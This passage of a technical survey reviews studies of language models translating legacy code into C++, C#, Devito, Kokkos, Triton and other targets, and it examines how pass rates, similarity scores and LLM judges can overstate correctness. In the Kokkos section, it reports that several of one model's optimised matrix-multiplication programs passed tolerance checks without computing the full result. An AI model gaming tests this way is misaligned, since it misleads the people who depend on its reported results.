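In *LLM-Assisted Translation of Legacy FORTRAN Codes to C++*, Ranasinghe, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied how models that a laboratory can run on its own machines translate short programs. They chose 344 Fortran programs that already had C++ counterparts. Of these, 243 came from Rosetta Code, a public website with solutions to the same tasks in many languages, and 101 came from DataRaceBench, a collection for testing tools that look for errors in parallel programs.

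The researchers repeated each request because a model's answers vary. They asked each of four models for 128 translations of every program on their own hardware, or about 44,000 per model. They asked for only 25 translations of each program on a commercial cloud service, which had stricter limits. The models were versions of Llama 3.1 and 3.3, Mistral Large and OpenCodeInterpreter, with between 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

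Larger models generally produced more code that compiled. Some programs compiled on every attempt and others on only some, a difference that a single attempt per program would have hidden. When a program compiles only some of the time, a team can ask the model again until the result compiles, but that result may still be incorrect.

Some of the translations that failed to compile may have been correct. The prompt asked for modern C++, but the researchers used version 5.3 of the g++ compiler, which dates from 2015 and lacks much of the C++17 standard. A correct translation that used a newer library function would not compile. On the researchers' own hardware, most errors fell into a category that they attributed to missing library declarations. One error message in this category, "is not a member of 'std'", also appears when code uses a name from a later version of the standard library.

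Results also depended on the platform. Translations by the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 compiled about equally often on the laboratory's machines. On the cloud service, Llama 3.3 did about as well as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Most errors on the cloud service were syntax errors, possibly because its smaller limit of 4,096 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) cut some translations off in the middle, which causes a syntax error. The two platforms' settings differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference was responsible.

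#### Similar output is not correct output

Ranasinghe and colleagues also compared the translations with the C++ counterparts using CodeBLEU, which measures similarity in wording and structure. The models' scores hardly differed. On Rosetta Code, the Fortran and C++ solutions to a task are usually written separately, so a faithful translation of the Fortran can look quite unlike the C++.

The researchers ran each translation that compiled and compared its output with the Fortran program's. They split both outputs into words and numbers, rounded the numbers to four decimal places, and calculated a Jaro-Winkler score, which measures how similar two sequences are. The rounding prevents some false failures, since it treats 0.0 and 0.00000000 as equal. It also hides errors in small quantities, because 0.00004 and 0.00001 both become zero.

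The similarity score is a bigger problem for judging correctness. The underlying Jaro score is

J = (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m) / 3

where a and b are the lengths of the two sequences, m is the number of matching items and t is half the number of matching items that appear in a different order. The Winkler version adds a bonus for up to four matching items at the start. Suppose a program prints ten numbers and the last one is wrong. Then nine items match, J is (0.9 + 0.9 + 1) / 3, or 0.933, and the bonus raises it to 0.96. If the last number is the answer the program was written to find, the translation is useless despite a score of 0.96.

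Some DataRaceBench programs deliberately contain data races, which occur when parallel parts of a program access the same memory without coordination and at least one of them writes to it. Such a program can print different results on two runs, so the output of a correct translation may differ from that of the source program.

### APL to C#

APL is a programming language that uses special symbols for calculations on whole arrays. `×/3 7 2 5` multiplies the four numbers and gives 210, and `(+⌿X)÷≢X` is the average of X. Ramadan, Borchani and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark and SimCorp, a Copenhagen software company, translated APL into C# (*Neural Code Translation of Legacy Code*, 2026).

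Some models can't reliably read APL's symbols. Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Qwen3-32B's tokenizer represents about 72% of APL's symbols as single tokens, while CodeLlama's does so for 35% and needs several tokens for most of the others. The tokenizer of an older DeepSeek model replaces the division sign with a marker for unknown characters, so the model receives the formula for the average without its division sign and can only infer the missing symbol. Ramadan and colleagues chose Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 for their experiments partly because of how their tokenizers handle APL's symbols, and also tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

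Types are another obstacle, because an APL function can accept a single number, a list or a table without the type declaration that C# normally requires. A one-line APL function that checks whether values belong to a collection needs a separate C# method for each combination of argument types, and Ramadan and colleagues list eight for integers in up to two dimensions alone. APL also counts positions from 1 and C# from 0, so a translation can run normally but return the element next to the correct one.

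In large APL systems, programmers often note the expected types in a comment at the top of a function. The researchers wrote a tool that turns this comment into a C# method signature and adds it to the prompt. The signature supplies type information that the code lacks, but only for functions that have such a comment.

They compared four ways of translating:

- A model trained on pairs of APL and C# programs translates directly.
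- One model describes the APL program in English, and another translates it with the help of the description.
- The system looks up relevant passages in collections of common APL expressions and gives the model a summary.
- The model receives compiler errors and test results, and revises its translation up to five times.

Ramadan and colleagues used 1,066 training examples for APL translation and ran the final test on 49 functions from production systems. To pass, a translation had to compile and give the expected outputs. They concluded that models can translate a wide range of APL programs and that the extra guidance improved the results significantly. Each function changes the pass rate by about two percentage points, and a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so small differences between the methods are weak evidence that one is better.

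The revising method uses the same tests for feedback and for the final score, a weakness it shares with the repair round that Kowalczuk and colleagues gave their models. Its results show what a team can achieve if it already has good tests, which many owners of legacy code lack.

Of the three main sets of training examples, the production functions had the strongest influence on accuracy, even though they were the smallest set. There were 143 of them, including the 49 in the test, compared with 800 hand-written pairs and 320 from Rosetta Code. A company with an unusual codebase might therefore gain more from translating a hundred of its own functions by hand than from collecting many public examples. This advantage may not carry over to other companies, because the test functions resembled those used in training.

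### Why one result is 98% and another 42%

The gap between OpenAI's 97.9% and Legacy-Bench's 42.5% is larger than it looks, because the 42.5% includes bug fixing, which agents do much better than migration. Legacy-Bench's rate for migrations alone is a closer comparison, and it is 25% or less based on the reported ratios.

Newer models explain some of the difference, since Legacy-Bench came out in April 2026, more than six months before OpenAI's evaluation, and models improved quickly in between. But they are unlikely to explain all of it. GPT 5.5, a near successor of GPT-5.3-Codex, already passed 70% of the hidden tests on Vals AI's COBOL programs when that benchmark came out. Vals AI counts single tests while Legacy-Bench counts whole tasks, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that models from that period could handle ordinary COBOL programs and that many of the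 Legacy-Bench tasks are unusually hard.

Different scoring methods can also produce a wide gap between results for code of the same quality. Suppose each program has 29 tests, as in the payroll task, and each test has an independent 97.9% chance of passing. Then only 54% of programs would pass every test (0.979^29). In practice, one fault often causes several tests to fail, so the share of programs that pass every test would be higher. Scoring could explain a large part of the gap if OpenAI's 97.9% is an average over tests, like its headline figure for MultiLangBench, but none of it if 97.9% is the share of programs that pass every test.

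Pass rates also depend on how strict the tests are. A test that compares files byte by byte rejects a program whose output is missing one space, even if a test that compares the values would accept it. Legacy-Bench's tasks often require exact formats. The same translator would score lower on such tests than on ones that compare values, and the difference would be largest for COBOL, where exact formats are common.

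The published results can't show how much each of these causes contributes, because the models, programs, tests and agent software all differ at once. Running GPT-6.1 Sol on the migration tasks of Legacy-Bench would show how much is due to newer models. Scoring the same translations both by single tests and by whole programs would show the effect of the counting rule. Running one model in one agent on both collections, with the same standard of correctness, would show whether the programs themselves are harder.

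## Studies of translation into domain-specific languages

Two studies of translation into DSLs report high success rates but used very different checks. Hou and Yang (2026), in *AI Agent for Reverse-Engineering Legacy Finite-Difference Code and Translating to Devito*, gave 10 of their 13 translations (76.9%) a grade A, based on automatic code inspection and an LLM judge. Bhatia, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Code Transpilation with LLMs*, accepted a translation only if a solver proved it equivalent to the source program, which happened for 137 of 138 programs (99.3%). The solver would catch nearly all silent errors, including ones that inspection and an LLM judge could easily miss.

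### What changes when the target is a DSL

Mainstream languages have similar loops, arrays and assignments, so a translator can often work almost line by line. In many DSLs, programmers don't write the loops. In GT4Py, a Python DSL for weather and climate code, scientists still write the stencil, the formula that combines a grid point with its neighbours. *Pyroclast* (2026) explains that Devito derives the stencil from the equation being solved. A translator targeting Devito therefore has to recover that equation from the original code, along with the boundary conditions and the time-stepping method.

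*Guided Tensor Lifting* (Li, de Souza Magalhães and colleagues, 2025) describes a short C function that GPT-4 translated both correctly and incorrectly into TACO, a language for calculations on arrays of any number of dimensions. The function multiplies a matrix by a vector, using two pointers to step through them. In TACO, the whole function is `Result(i) = Mat1(i,j) * Mat2(j)`, which sums over `j` because `j` does not appear on the left. GPT-4 proposed an equivalent of this line, but also `r(f) = m1(i,f) * m2(f)`, which is valid TACO but sums over the wrong index. For a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the vector (5, 6), the correct result is (17, 39), and the incorrect line gives (20, 36). Both results add up to 56. The totals agree for every square matrix, so a test that compared only the sum of the outputs would never find this error.

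Training data also contains few examples of most DSLs. When Bhatia and colleagues asked GPT-4o to translate a C++ function for MLX, Apple's array library, its answer relied on a header file that does not exist. Hou and Yang found that models wrote Devito calls that were out of date or had never existed, which they attribute to old examples in the training data. Models also misuse functions with familiar names. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) tests models on Triton, a language embedded in Python for writing GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. Some models used Triton's `tl.min` to pick the smaller of two numbers, as Python's `min` does, but `tl.min` finds the smallest element along one axis of an array.

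More training examples seem to improve correctness. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) measured translation from PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning, into HIP, AMD's language for GPUs. GPT-5's translations compiled 75.5% of the time but were correct only 24.0% of the time. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, was correct 34.0% of the time after training on a large collection of AMD kernels. HIP is a general GPU language rather than a narrow DSL, but public examples of it are also scarce.

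### Fortran to Devito

Hou and Yang use retrieval to supply the missing examples. Their system splits Devito's code and documentation into 6,295 pieces and links related ones in a graph. For each Fortran program, an analyser identifies features such as the type of equation, the number of dimensions and the boundary conditions. The system then searches the graph for matching material and gives the model the 15 best results along with the Fortran code. In a test of the search with 11 queries, 96.4% of the top five results were relevant. This test did not measure whether the translations were correct.

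#### How the final score is built

The system rates each translation in two ways. A static score covers five dimensions: execution, structure, use of the Devito API (the library's set of permitted calls), parameters, and fidelity to the original equations. An LLM judge, GPT OSS 120B, then reads both programs and gives a single score. Hou and Yang used a different model for judging than for translating, because models tend to overrate their own output. They combine the two scores as

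final score = (1 − λ) × static score + λ × judge's score

The weights can be worked out from the published results. All 13 final scores fit λ = 0.5 and a static score in which parameters and fidelity count for 10% each and the other three dimensions for 80%. Every translation scored 1.00 on those three, so the formula reduces to

final score = 0.40 + 0.05 × parameters + 0.05 × fidelity + 0.50 × judge's score

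These are seven of the 13 cases, with the two one-dimensional wave programs in one row because their scores were identical:

| Case | Parameters | Fidelity | Judge | Final score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic wave, 2D | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.941 | A |
| Heat equation, Crank–Nicolson | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.930 | A |
| Legacy advection | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.886 | A |
| Poisson equation, Jacobi | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.827 | A |
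| Advection, upwind | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.780 | B |
| Wave equation, 1D (two cases) | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.729 | B |

The Crank–Nicolson program has the lowest fidelity of the 13 programs but the second-highest final score. Even with a fidelity of zero, it would have scored 0.90 and still received an A.

Such a program can fail if the translation changes its numerical method. The Crank–Nicolson method averages the heat flow at the current and next time steps, so it must solve a system of equations at every step, but it stays stable with long time steps. A translator could replace it with a simpler method that uses only the current values. The new program would still solve the heat equation, but with the original time step its numbers could grow without limit. The scores don't show whether this happened. The judge might have accepted such a change, because its instructions specify a valid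 solution "within the same PDE framework", which a different method for the same equation could satisfy.

The judge's half of the final score accounts for nearly all the variation between cases, ranging from 0.25 to 0.45, while the static half ranges only from 0.477 to 0.492. Hou and Yang cite a positive correlation between the two scores as evidence that their method is valid. The correlation calculated from the published results is about 0.27, which could easily be chance with only 13 cases.

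The threshold for an A is also lenient. The system rates translations that score at least 0.85 as excellent and does not revise them further, but three of the ten A grades are below 0.85, so only seven of the 13 translations (54%) meet the system's own standard. The system also uses the score to decide which translations to revise, so the final scores partly measure how well it satisfies its own checks.

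#### Whether anyone ran the code

Hou and Yang list the "execution" score among the static dimensions and base it on features such as correct syntax, complete imports and exception handling, so it does not mean that a program ran. They do not describe running any translated program or comparing its output with that of the Fortran program.

The 76.9% is therefore not a pass rate, and comparing it with the rates for COBOL or C++ would be misleading. The translations may well be correct, but the study offers little evidence either way. Differential testing would have taken little effort for 13 small programs. Some of the equations also have exact solutions for simple starting conditions, which would have provided a second way to check the results.

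#### Three kinds of error

Hou and Yang also collected typical errors that models make without retrieval:

- **Invented calls.** The model writes `u.dx.backward`, for example, as if Devito offered the backward derivative under that name.
- **Devito imported but unused.** The program imports Devito and then does all the calculations in ordinary Python loops with NumPy, a general array library.
- **Misplaced boundary conditions.** The model passes them to Devito as an argument that does not exist, or overwrites the edge values after each step instead of including them as equations.

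Different checks catch these errors. Checking the code against a list of permitted calls, or running it once, should expose an invented call. A program that doesn't use Devito may still pass every output comparison, so only inspecting the code can show that it isn't a translation into Devito. A program with a misplaced boundary condition can run but give wrong values, which start at the edges and spread inwards.

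Hou and Yang's correction of the NumPy example changes the grid spacing slightly, which is enough to shift the results. The NumPy program divides a length of 1 by its 100 grid points to get a spacing of 0.01. The corrected version leaves the spacing to Devito, which divides the length by the 99 gaps between the points and gets about 0.0101. Over the example's 500 time steps, that difference alone moves the simulated pulse by about 2.5 grid positions, though both programs would show a plausible moving pulse.

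A wrong derivative is just as hard to see in the code. One of the faulty programs simulates a wave moving to the right with the upwind method. This requires the backward difference, but the program uses Devito's `u.dx`, which gives the central difference. If three neighbouring grid points, one unit apart, have the values 1, 2 and 4, the backward difference at the middle point is (2 − 1) / 1 = 1, and the central difference is (4 − 1) / 2 = 1.5. Both are valid derivatives and the code runs with either, so checks on syntax, structure and permitted calls miss the error.

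The error matters more the longer the program runs. With a wave speed of 1 and a time step of 0.5, the middle value after one step is 1.5 with the backward difference and 1.25 with the central one. Central differences are also unstable with this simple time-stepping method, so at these settings a ripple four grid points long grows by about 12% per step, or roughly 70,000-fold in 100 steps. Comparing outputs with the Fortran program would reveal the error on most inputs, even after one step, but not, for example, in a test that starts from a straight line such as 1, 2 and 3, where both differences equal 1.

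### Proving translations correct with LLMLift

Lifting means translating low-level code into a more abstract language, and verified lifting adds a proof that the two programs are equivalent. Older tools searched for the translation by trying many combinations of operators, with hand-written rules to narrow the search. LLMLift, the system built by Bhatia and colleagues, replaces this search with GPT-4:

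1. The prompt contains the source program and a short Python definition of each DSL operator. GPT-4 rewrites the program as a single expression made of these operators, called the program summary.
2. If the program has loops, GPT-4 also proposes a loop invariant for each one. An invariant is a statement that is true before and after every pass through the loop.
3. A parser rejects answers that use anything other than the permitted operators.
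4. A solver tries to prove that the summary and the source program give the same result for every input.
5. Fixed rules turn the proven summary into code in the DSL.

If the proof fails, GPT-4 tries again, with a limit of 50 requests for summaries and 10 requests for invariants for each summary.

For a loop that adds two lists, `base` and `active`, element by element, the invariant is that after `i` passes the output contains the sums of the first `i` pairs of elements. The solver has to prove that the invariant holds at the start, when `i` is 0 and the output is empty; that if it holds after `i` passes, it holds after one more; and that when the loop ends, it implies that the output equals the summary. This is a proof by induction, so it covers lists of every length.

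The solver also rejects silent errors. One test program blends two images by calculating `base + active − base × active / 255` for each pair of pixels. The program drops fractions, so pixel values of 100 and 50 give 131. In one of GPT-4's attempts, the subtracted term came to zero for these values, so the result would have been 150. This version follows all the rules for a summary, but the solver could not prove it equivalent to the original program, and LLMLift discarded it.

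#### Results and limits

Bhatia and colleagues tested LLMLift on four targets and compared it with the best earlier tool for each:

| Target | Source language | Proven translations | Earlier tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark (data processing on many machines) | Java | 44 of 45 | 40 of 45 |
| Instructions for programmable network switches | C | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| TACO | C++ | 60 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
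| TensIR (array operations for several platforms) | C++ | 23 of 23 | 23 of 23 |

These figures count the programs for which LLMLift found a translation and a proof within its limits. In the formula for accepted translations, the proof brings m, the share of wrong translations that pass the check, close to zero. A less capable model would therefore leave more programs untranslated, but it would not cause more wrong translations to be accepted. LLMLift proved 23 TensIR translations when GPT-4 produced the summary first and the invariants afterwards, and 20 when it produced both at once.

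The proof compares the source program with the Python definitions of the operators, not with the DSL itself, so it would miss a mistake in a definition or in the final rewriting rules. Data types can also cause errors. One of the examples turns a C++ function on integers into the NumPy expression `a + b - 255`. For pixels of 100 and 50, the C++ function returns −105. If the images are stored as 8-bit unsigned integers, which cannot hold negative numbers, the NumPy result wraps around to 151.

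LLMLift handles only functions without side effects, so it cannot translate code that writes to files or changes shared data. It also does not support pointers or objects. None of the test programs needed them, but much real C and C++ code does. The solver's feedback to the model is also limited to whether the proof succeeded. A counterexample (an input on which the two programs differ) might help the model correct its answer.

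#### A later system for TACO

*Guided Tensor Lifting* assumes that GPT-4's wrong answers are often close to the right one. Its system, STAGG, prompts GPT-4 for ten TACO expressions and uses them to estimate which operators and array shapes are likely. It then searches systematically through similar expressions. Each candidate must first match the source program's output on random inputs and then pass a bounded model checker, which examines all inputs up to a fixed size.

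STAGG solved 76 of 77 problems, while GPT-4's own suggestions solved only 34 (44%). C2TACO, an earlier tool that LLMLift was also compared with, solved 67. Both studies took most of their problems from C2TACO's collection, yet LLMLift had a perfect score on TACO. LLMLift gives the model definitions of the operators and lets it try again after a failed proof, whereas the GPT-4 baseline used one set of suggestions. The checks and extra attempts probably explain much of LLMLift's success.

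STAGG can handle some code that uses pointers, such as the matrix example, but its guarantee is weaker in one respect because it can miss errors that appear only on inputs above the size limit. It also checks equivalence with exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers, the rounded decimals that computers normally use. Many useful optimisations change the rounding, so a check that required identical floating-point results would reject good translations. However, the proof cannot show how large the rounding differences will be.

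Nobody seems to have combined a language model with proof to translate code into Devito. The idea is plausible, because researchers applied verified lifting to stencil loops as early as 2016, without a language model.

### Fortran to Kokkos

Kokkos is a C++ library that lets the same program run on GPUs from different manufacturers. It is more general than Devito or TACO, and a translator can keep the original loops if it expresses them through Kokkos's parallel operations. Two studies evaluated such translations by running both the original and the translated programs.

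Gupta, Kamalakkannan and colleagues (2025), in *From Legacy Fortran to Portable Kokkos*, built a system of agents that translates, compiles, tests and speeds up Fortran kernels without human help. In the version revised in October 2026, they ran four models five times on each of six kernels, for a total of 120 runs. The agents could make up to ten repairs each for compile errors, crashes and wrong outputs.

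| Model | Runs with a correct translation | Runs that also completed all five rounds of optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| o4-mini-high | 28 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |

The most realistic kernel, taken from a climate model and split over two files, was also the hardest overall. GPT-5 translated it correctly in all five runs, but the other three models did so in only six of their 15 runs combined.

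The test was stricter for some kernels than for others. For five kernels, the system checked that the outputs matched those of the Fortran program within a tolerance. The sixth uses random numbers, so the system checked only that its output was not zero, and a translation with wrong statistics could have passed. For the climate kernel, the Fortran and Kokkos programs originally filled their arrays with random numbers in different orders, so their inputs differed and correct translations would have failed. Gupta and colleagues fixed this by making each starting value depend on its position.

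Several of Qwen's optimised programs for matrix multiplication passed the comparison by staying within the tolerance, even though they didn't calculate the full result. Gupta and colleagues noticed because the reported speeds exceeded what the hardware could reach. They might have missed a program that skipped less of the work. They suggest using new random inputs for each trial, which would make such shortcuts easier to catch.

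#### A whole climate model

Ren, Shimokawabe and Yashiro (2026), in *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent*, ported much of the climate model NICAM from Fortran to C++ with Kokkos. Claude Code, running mainly Claude Fable 5, wrote all the new model code under human direction. The port covers one configuration of NICAM. It replaced 140,000 lines of Fortran with 35,000 lines of C++, partly because the researchers left out options they did not need. They gave the agent 797 instructions over 23 active days, and using the language model would have cost about $5,600 at list prices.

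They first tested routines individually. They saved each routine's inputs and outputs from a Fortran run, gave the same inputs to the new routine, and normally required its outputs to match within a relative error of 10^-13 or an absolute error of 10^-12. After adding a component, they ran the whole model for 30 or 60 time steps and compared the results with the Fortran version's.

The longer runs exposed a silent error. The radiation reaching the ground was consistently wrong, although all the routines had passed their tests. The agent had left out the code that calculates the surface temperature when the full model starts. The routine tests could not detect this because they supplied the correct temperature from the saved Fortran data. Any test that feeds a routine with the source program's data bypasses the code that should produce those data, so it cannot detect errors there.

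Over longer periods, tiny rounding differences grow until two correct versions of an atmospheric model predict different weather. Ren and colleagues therefore ran each version 100 times for ten simulated days, changing the starting temperatures by at most 10^-10 degrees. They compared 59 quantities, such as global averages and energy budgets. For each quantity they calculated

z = (value in the Kokkos run − mean of the Fortran runs) / standard deviation of the Fortran runs

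In both versions, 95.3% of the z values lay between −2 and 2. This is good evidence against large errors, but small ones would barely change the percentage. Shifting a normally distributed quantity by 0.3 standard deviations, for example, would lower the share in this range only from 95.4% to 94.5%. The full distributions also overlapped substantially, which is stronger evidence. Still, the comparison covers global quantities in one configuration, so an error confined to a small region might not show.

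No one seems to have published a success rate for language models translating code into GT4Py yet. *Performance Portability Explained* (2026) describes how a computational scientist rewrote part of the ICON weather and climate model in GT4Py and reproduced the Fortran results. It notes that moving to Python makes it harder to port a program piece by piece, because the old and new modules must exchange data across languages. That could also make errors harder to locate, since a team can't as easily replace one module, run the full model and compare the results.

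### GPU kernels in Triton

Work on GPU kernels shows how much the target language matters. This work is not always strictly translation, because the model may start from a PyTorch operation rather than a complete program.

*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) kept the model, prompts and hardware the same and changed only the target language. No first attempt passed in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPUs, while 10.7% passed in Triton, a domain-specific language (DSL). A DSL can therefore be an easier target than a more general language.

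*TileBench* (2026) compared Triton with cuTile, a similar but newer language from NVIDIA. It gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 up to ten rounds to write and improve kernels for 45 operations. In Triton, each model produced correct kernels that ran faster than PyTorch for 38 operations. In cuTile, both models produced correct kernels for fewer operations, and Opus 4.7 used about 60% more tokens. On *RealisticTritonBench*, which takes its tasks from real AI software, models passed all the tests in 43.23% of cases. The rates for Triton range from about 11% to 84%, but the tasks, models and number of attempts differ.

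The type of error changed with the language too. In the comparison of CUDA and Triton, 80% of the CUDA failures were compile errors, mostly in the C++ code that connects a kernel to the rest of the program. Triton does not need that code, and its failures came from errors in indexing and masking arrays inside the kernel. A mask marks the positions that the GPU should skip. For example, a kernel that processes 1,000 numbers in blocks of 256 needs four blocks, and the last block must skip the 24 positions past the end of the array. A kernel without the mask can still compile and run, and a test with 1,024 numbers would not reveal the mistake, because that many numbers fill the four blocks exactly.

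## Studies that classify errors, and what compilers and static analysis miss

*Lost in Translation* (Pan, Sankar and colleagues, 2023) tested seven models on 43,379 translations among C, C++, Go, Java and Python. The source code consisted of 1,663 short programs from CodeNet, AVATAR and EvalPlus, plus 37 files from two open-source projects. Average success rates ranged from 2.1% for the weakest model to 47.3% for GPT-4. Of the failed translations, 77.8% did not compile, 8.4% crashed and 13.4% finished with the wrong output.

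The 47.3% figure understates GPT-4's success on short programs. It is an unweighted average of five collections, so the 37 project files carry two fifths of the weight. GPT-4 succeeded on only three of those files, and those three seem to have passed only a Python syntax check, because no translated project got as far as running its tests. Over all 6,197 attempts, GPT-4 succeeded about 75% of the time.

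### The bugs in GPT-4's translations

Pan and colleagues grouped the bugs in GPT-4's 1,558 failed translations by cause. Eight people spent about 630 hours examining the translations and labelled 1,748 bugs. The last column below shows approximately whether a compiler for the target language would normally reject the program.

| Bug | Share of bugs | Rejected by a compiler? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule of the target language | 24.3% | Yes |
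| Missing library import | 8.6% | Yes |
| Missing definition | 2.4% | Yes |
| Source-language syntax left in place | 2.4% | Yes |
| Wrong data type | 11.5% | Sometimes |
| Input read incorrectly | 18.1% | Rarely |
| Library call replaced by something that behaves differently | 7.1% | Rarely |
| Logic added or left out | 6.7% | Rarely |
| Output formatted incorrectly | 3.9% | No |
| Wrong loop or condition | 2.6% | No |
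| Wrong operator | 0.6% | Rarely |
| Model limits and problems with the experiment | 11.7% | Varies |

By this count, a compiler would catch about 38% of the bugs and miss about 39%. The split is imprecise because a compiler would catch some bugs classified as missing logic. For example, some C programs lost a line such as `#define MAX 101`, and the compiler would report `MAX` as undeclared wherever the program still uses it.

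Compilers catch only some data type errors. They reject a number where a function needs text, but they accept a numeric type that is too small for the values it must hold. For example, GPT-4 translated Python's `float`, which has 64 bits, into Java's `Float`, which has 32. The Java program compiled and failed only because one test used a very large number.

Bugs in reading input are common here partly because contest programs read all their data from a stream of text. In one case, the C translation read only two of the three numbers on a line and set the third to zero. EvalPlus, which tests functions directly, had only one such bug, and the open-source projects had none. The 18.1% is therefore a poor guide to other kinds of software.

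A wrong constant can be just as hard to notice. One C program initialized a variable called `max` to −1, but the Python translation initialized it to the largest value in a list. Both initial values are valid Python.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations*, give an example of changed library behaviour. A C++ function accepts identifiers with two capital letters followed by four digits, such as AB1234. Its library call requires the whole text to match. StarCoder2-15B's Java version dropped the markers for the start and end of the text and called `find()`, which looks for a match anywhere, so it would also accept XAB12345. The Java code is valid, and any test that uses only correct identifiers would pass.

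### Fewer compile errors, about as many wrong outputs

In *Algorithm-Based Pipeline for Reliable and Intent-Preserving Code Translation with LLMs*, Dipto, Mondal and Roy (2026) reused the AVATAR and CodeNet programs that Pan and colleagues had prepared. Five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, made 4,495 direct translations between Python and Java, in both directions, and 67.7% passed every test. The table compares the breakdown of failures in the two studies, with the 2026 figures combining all five models.

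| Result of failed translations | Python to Java, 2023 | Python to Java, 2026 | Java to Python, 2023 | Java to Python, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 72.4% | 19.7% | 57.4% | 6.8% |
| Crashes | 14.8% | 49.2% | 27.1% | 61.3% |
| Finishes with a wrong output | 12.5% | 30.5% | 15.1% | 31.5% |
| Does not finish | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Wrong outputs made up a larger share of failures in 2026 than in 2023, mainly because there were fewer failures of other kinds. In 2023, about a fifth of translations were correct, roughly 62% did not compile and 11% gave a wrong output. In 2026, 4% did not compile and 10% gave a wrong output. The studies cover different language pairs, so the difference between 11% and 10% means little, but compile errors have clearly fallen much further than wrong outputs. Many of the 2023 translations that did not compile probably also had logical errors,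 which went undetected because the code could not run.

The errors differed greatly between models. Llama 4 Maverick's translations accounted for 285 of the 803 crashes, many of them because the program could not start or find a component it needed. GPT-4o failed on 87 of its 450 translations from Python to Java. Of those 87 failures, only 6 did not compile, while 55 ran normally but gave a wrong output.

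Dipto and colleagues also had each model first describe the source program as an algorithm in plain language and then write the target program from that description alone. This raised the share of correct translations to 78.5% and cut compile errors from 192 to about 72. For Python to Java, however, the number of wrong outputs stayed about the same, going from 219 to about 225.

Studies of other kinds of code have found a similar pattern. In the APL translations by Ramadan and colleagues, wrong behaviour was the main cause of failure, while compile errors and crashes were rarer and easier for the model to fix. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) tested models, including GPT-5.5, on writing programs for the industrial controllers that run machinery, rather than on translation. Of the 6,020 programs, 8.65% did not build and 12.39% ran to the end but behaved incorrectly. Only 0.03% built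 but failed before finishing, so a crash would have warned the user in almost none of the faulty cases.

#### Errors that appear only when other code calls the translation

Fan and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. They classified 570 failed translations of single methods:

- 49.4% had static semantic errors, meaning that the grammar was valid but the names, types or signatures did not fit together.
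- 27.5% had logical errors.
- 18.2% had syntax errors.
- 4.9% had runtime errors.

The sample includes older neural translators and language models, which partly explains the many early errors. Mismatched function signatures made up 70% of the static semantic errors. In one example, a C# method took and returned arrays (`int[]`), but the tests expected lists (`List<int>`). Such a method can be valid on its own and fail only when the test calls it. In a larger program the mismatch is a real fault, but the compiler will report it.

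Signature mismatches accounted for 53% of the 150 failed class translations that Fan and colleagues examined, and some of these translations may also have unrecorded logical errors.

*TransLibEval* (2025) tests the translation of code that relies on third-party libraries. Only 6.3% of the errors were syntactic. The largest group involved calls to library functions, followed by references to the libraries themselves, such as a Java program that still tried to import Python's NumPy. A compiler would reject that import, but it would accept a call to a real function that does something slightly different from the original.

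### The target language and integer division

The same mistake can stop one program from compiling, make another crash and make a third give wrong results. In the experiment by Kowalczuk and colleagues, 34.2% of Codestral's translations into Go did not compile, compared with less than 0.2% of its translations into Python. But 31.6% of the Python programs crashed. Of the translations into Java, fewer than 4% did not compile, 6.8% crashed and 12.5% gave wrong outputs.

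Python checks little more than syntax before it runs a program. A misspelt variable name causes an error only when the program reaches that line, so an undefined name in a Python translation can go unnoticed if it is in a branch that no test runs. Java's compiler would report the name wherever it appeared.

Neither Java nor Python catches mistakes in translating whole-number division. Java's `/` drops the fraction when it divides two integers, according to *15.16.2 Division Operator /*, Microsoft's online copy of part of the Java specification. Python 3's `/` keeps the fraction, and a separate operator, `//`, rounds down.

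| Calculation | Java, `/` | Python 3, `/` | Python 3, `//` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 divided by 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| −7 divided by 2 | −3 | −3.5 | −4 |

Whether a translation mistake raises an error can depend on what the program does with the wrong value. Suppose a Java program splits 7 seats between 2 groups with `7 / 2`, which gives 3, and then adds up the results. The same expression in Python gives 3.5, and neither language reports an error. If the program instead used the result as a position in a list, Python would stop with an error, because positions must be whole numbers.

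Translating Java's `/` as Python's `//` fixes the result for positive integers but not for negative ones, because Java's integer division rounds towards zero and Python's `//` rounds down. The reverse translation has the same problem. Pan and colleagues list a Python program whose `i // 10` became `i / 10` in Java. They suggest applying Java's `Math.floor()` after the division, but integer division has already dropped the fraction by then. Java's `Math.floorDiv` gives the same result as Python's `//`.

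Copying `//` into Java unchanged would be a much cruder mistake, but easier to catch. Java treats the rest of the line as a comment, including the semicolon that ends the statement, so the program usually fails to compile.

Static analysis can catch some of these errors. If the translator keeps Java's type information and writes `half: int = 7 / 2`, a Python type checker will report that the result is not an integer. Some tools for Java warn about `double half = 7 / 2`, which compiles and stores 3.0. A type checker can't detect the error with negative numbers, because −3 and −4 are both integers.

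### Compiled programs with wrong checksums

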